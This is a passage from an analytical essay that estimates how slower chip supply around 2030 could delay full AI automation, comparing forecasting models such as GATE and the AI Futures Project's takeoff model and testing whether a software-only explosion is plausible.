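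At one order of magnitude a year, AI would cover that distance by spring 2033, close to the 2034 date reported for GATE. The dates agree partly by luck, since GATE's growth rates change over time and its planner spends trillions of dollars on chips from the start.

Suppose chip supply tightens at the beginning of 2030, within the period when AI demand could use up leading-edge wafer capacity. Epoch AI allows the training requirement to be anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and the delay varies greatly over that range:

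| Training requirement | Orders to go in 2025 | Delay if algorithms keep pace | Delay if algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 4.8 | None | None |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 8.3 | 1.4 years | 5 years |
| 10⁴¹ | 12.8 | 3.3 years | 11.7 years |

Under GATE's default requirement, slow chip supply would delay full automation from 2033 to late 2034 or to 2038, depending on how algorithms respond. If the requirement is near the bottom of the range, modellers can ignore the slowdown, because AI would reach full automation before supply tightened.

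The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence about the training requirement than comparisons with the brain. It sets the requirement for automating coding by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Those time horizons don't settle how far away full automation is, because they measure software tasks and full automation also includes work such as plumbing and nursing. Still, the biological estimates are a weak basis for forecasting a five-year delay.

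Epoch AI also cites research showing that in training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ raw operations, moving data between chips could take so long that adding more chips barely speeds up training. If developers reach training runs of that size before full automation, slow chip supply would delay the training of a capable model less, although it would still limit how many copies they could run.

### A temporary shortage or a lasting slowdown

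The calculation so far treats slow chip growth as permanent, but a single construction delay could cause a temporary shortage. If hardware growth falls from 0.5 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for three years and then recovers when new fabs open, hardware ends up 0.9 orders behind. Hardware and algorithms together then grow by one order a year again, so any goal reached after the recovery is delayed by 0.9 years. If algorithms slow down and recover along with hardware, the delay is 1.8 years.

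The delay could be even shorter if chipmakers order so many fabs during the shortage that supply catches up with the old trend when they open. The shortage would then delay only the goals that AI would otherwise have reached before that point.

The delay causes a lasting slowdown when income from chips pays for the next fabs. In the growth equation for a fixed delay, with a reinvestment rate of 1, a two-year delay cuts the growth rate from 1.00 to 0.43 a year. In orders of magnitude, this is a fall from 0.43 to 0.19 a year, nearly as large as the fall in the permanent case.

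Outside investors can avoid a slowdown in chip supply until 2030 by paying for fabs in advance, but the limited supply of EUV machines will hold back growth for longer. The case with a permanent slowdown is therefore a better guide to the years around 2030. If ASML and its suppliers expand enough for hardware growth to recover later, the table overstates the delay for the most distant goals.

### Can algorithms improve without more chips?

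In GATE, a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress only indirectly, by shrinking the economy that pays for research. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume in their main model that compute for experiments is the only research input that matters. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips.

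The way AI companies use their chips suggests that experiments matter a lot. The same study, citing Epoch AI's estimates, assumes that final training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. OpenAI probably wouldn't use most of the rest for experiments if its researchers could make as much progress just by thinking. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* likewise projects that automated coding will add less and less as experiments run short of compute.

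The study's statistical test doesn't settle the question, however. The study compared large and small versions of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms are nearly the same within each family, so the comparison shows how much training compute alone contributes. Tenfold more compute raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold, and one shared slope explained about 95 percent of the variation within the groups after an adjustment for inefficient training. This is good evidence that training compute raises ability, but the comparison didn't involve inventing algorithms, so it can't show whether doing so requires compute.

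The historical record can't settle it either, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew together. The study's appendix therefore adds human researchers as a second input:

growth of algorithms = returns × (weight of compute × growth of experiment compute + weight of labour × growth of research labour)

For OpenAI, the paper uses an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives compute a weight of 0.33, labour a weight of 0.67 and returns of 0.95. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. In the earlier example, this formula implies that algorithmic progress falls by about a third when hardware growth drops from 0.5 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The goal eight orders of magnitude away is then delayed by about 5 years, compared with 2.6 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 9 years if it depends fully on hardware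 growth. For GATE's default requirement, with supply tightening in 2030, the delay would be about 3 years.

The same formula helps judge whether a software-only explosion is plausible. Suppose the supply of chips stops growing and AI does all the research. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. With a labour weight of 0.67 and returns of 0.95, ten times the labour raises algorithmic efficiency only 4.3-fold (10^0.64). That gain adds fewer researchers than the first one did, so the next gain is smaller still, and progress gradually slows.

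That result could change if better algorithms also gave AI better judgement about which experiments to run, because research labour would then grow faster than the number of copies. To keep progress from slowing, research labour would have to grow by about 1.6 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of algorithmic efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* simulates this possibility. In its median case, improvements in judgement alone aren't enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the previous one. In 38 percent of its simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

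Researchers could also adapt to a chip shortage by working on ideas that need less compute to test. The AI Futures Project considers this plausible once labs have vast amounts of AI labour, but leaves it out of the model. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need. However, the formula lets labour replace compute without limit, which probably overstates how far it can, since no number of researchers can learn how a large model behaves without training one.

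A chip shortage could delay full automation even if it didn't slow algorithmic research, because algorithmic efficiency may reach a limit. GATE includes such a limit, and Epoch AI considers a further 10,000-fold improvement more likely than not. If progress stopped there, algorithms would supply four of the 8.3 orders of magnitude needed for full automation, and hardware would have to supply the other 4.3. If hardware grew by 0.5 orders a year throughout, full automation would take 8.6 years. If hardware growth fell to 0.2 orders a year after five years, it would take 14 years, a delay of more than five years.

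These possibilities will matter most if AI takes over research at about the time wafers run short. METR's simplified model puts the automation of 99 percent of AI research at about 2032. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, so its date is easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. If the date is roughly right, the supply of research labour would jump within a few years of when chips become scarcer. Labs could then find out how much research AI can do with a limited number of chips.

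Before that, assuming that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute seems too pessimistic, because people and AI systems can do some useful research without extra compute. But labs use so much compute for experiments that assuming no dependence seems too optimistic. The intermediate delay of about 3 years is more defensible for GATE's default requirement, although it relies on one estimate for one company.

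### From the first capable system to enough chips

The date of full automation can mean either when developers first build AI that can do every task or when the world has enough chips to run it in place of every worker. Potlogea and Ho point out that GATE's published share of automated tasks measures the tasks AI can do, not the work it actually does.

In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year. AI can fully automate the task only if there is also enough compute for it to do more of the task than all human workers did before. Davidson's main measure of the transition, from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks, includes this compute requirement.

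GATE's treatment of the compute needed to run AI shows how far apart the two dates could be. Once training reaches 10^36.5 effective operations, a digital worker on the hardest task needs 10²⁴ a year. If developers stop training at 10³⁴ and make up the missing 2.5 orders of magnitude by running the AI for longer, each such worker needs 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as much. With 10³⁴ effective operations a year available for running AI, they could then support 100,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks, compared with the 3.6 billion human workers GATE starts with. The same compute would support 10 billion digital workers once training reached 10^36.5.

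Covering those last 2.5 orders of magnitude takes 2.5 years if effective compute grows by one order a year, 3.6 years at 0.7 orders a year, and more than six years at 0.4. A chip shortage can therefore delay wide deployment by years, even after AI has learned to do every task.

Davidson was more optimistic about running costs. He took 10¹⁵ operations a second as a standard estimate for the human brain and calculated that renting that much compute would cost about $10 an hour. He therefore expected AI to be cheaper than a person almost as soon as it could do the job, though he allowed that the first capable systems might be very expensive to run and that heavy demand might push up the price of chips.

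The number of chips is a tighter limit than the rental price. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also Davidson's estimate for a human brain. The 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 could therefore run about 15 million brains, if developers used them for nothing else. Each could work around the clock, about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week. Replacing 3.6 billion workers would take about 860 million H100-equivalents, or 57 times the number counted.

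If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that size in about 4.4 years; if it grows 62 percent a year, it will take 8.4 years. An algorithm that needed a tenth as much compute for the same work would cut these times to 1.9 and 3.6 years, and the difference between them from 4 years to 1.7. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the comparison between growth rates is more useful than the dates.

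Automating AI research takes far fewer chips than automating the whole economy, because labs employ thousands of researchers while the world employs billions of people. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI system that can replace a lab's entire coding staff using no more than 5 percent of the lab's compute. A lab could meet that standard years before chip factories have made enough chips to automate the rest of the economy.
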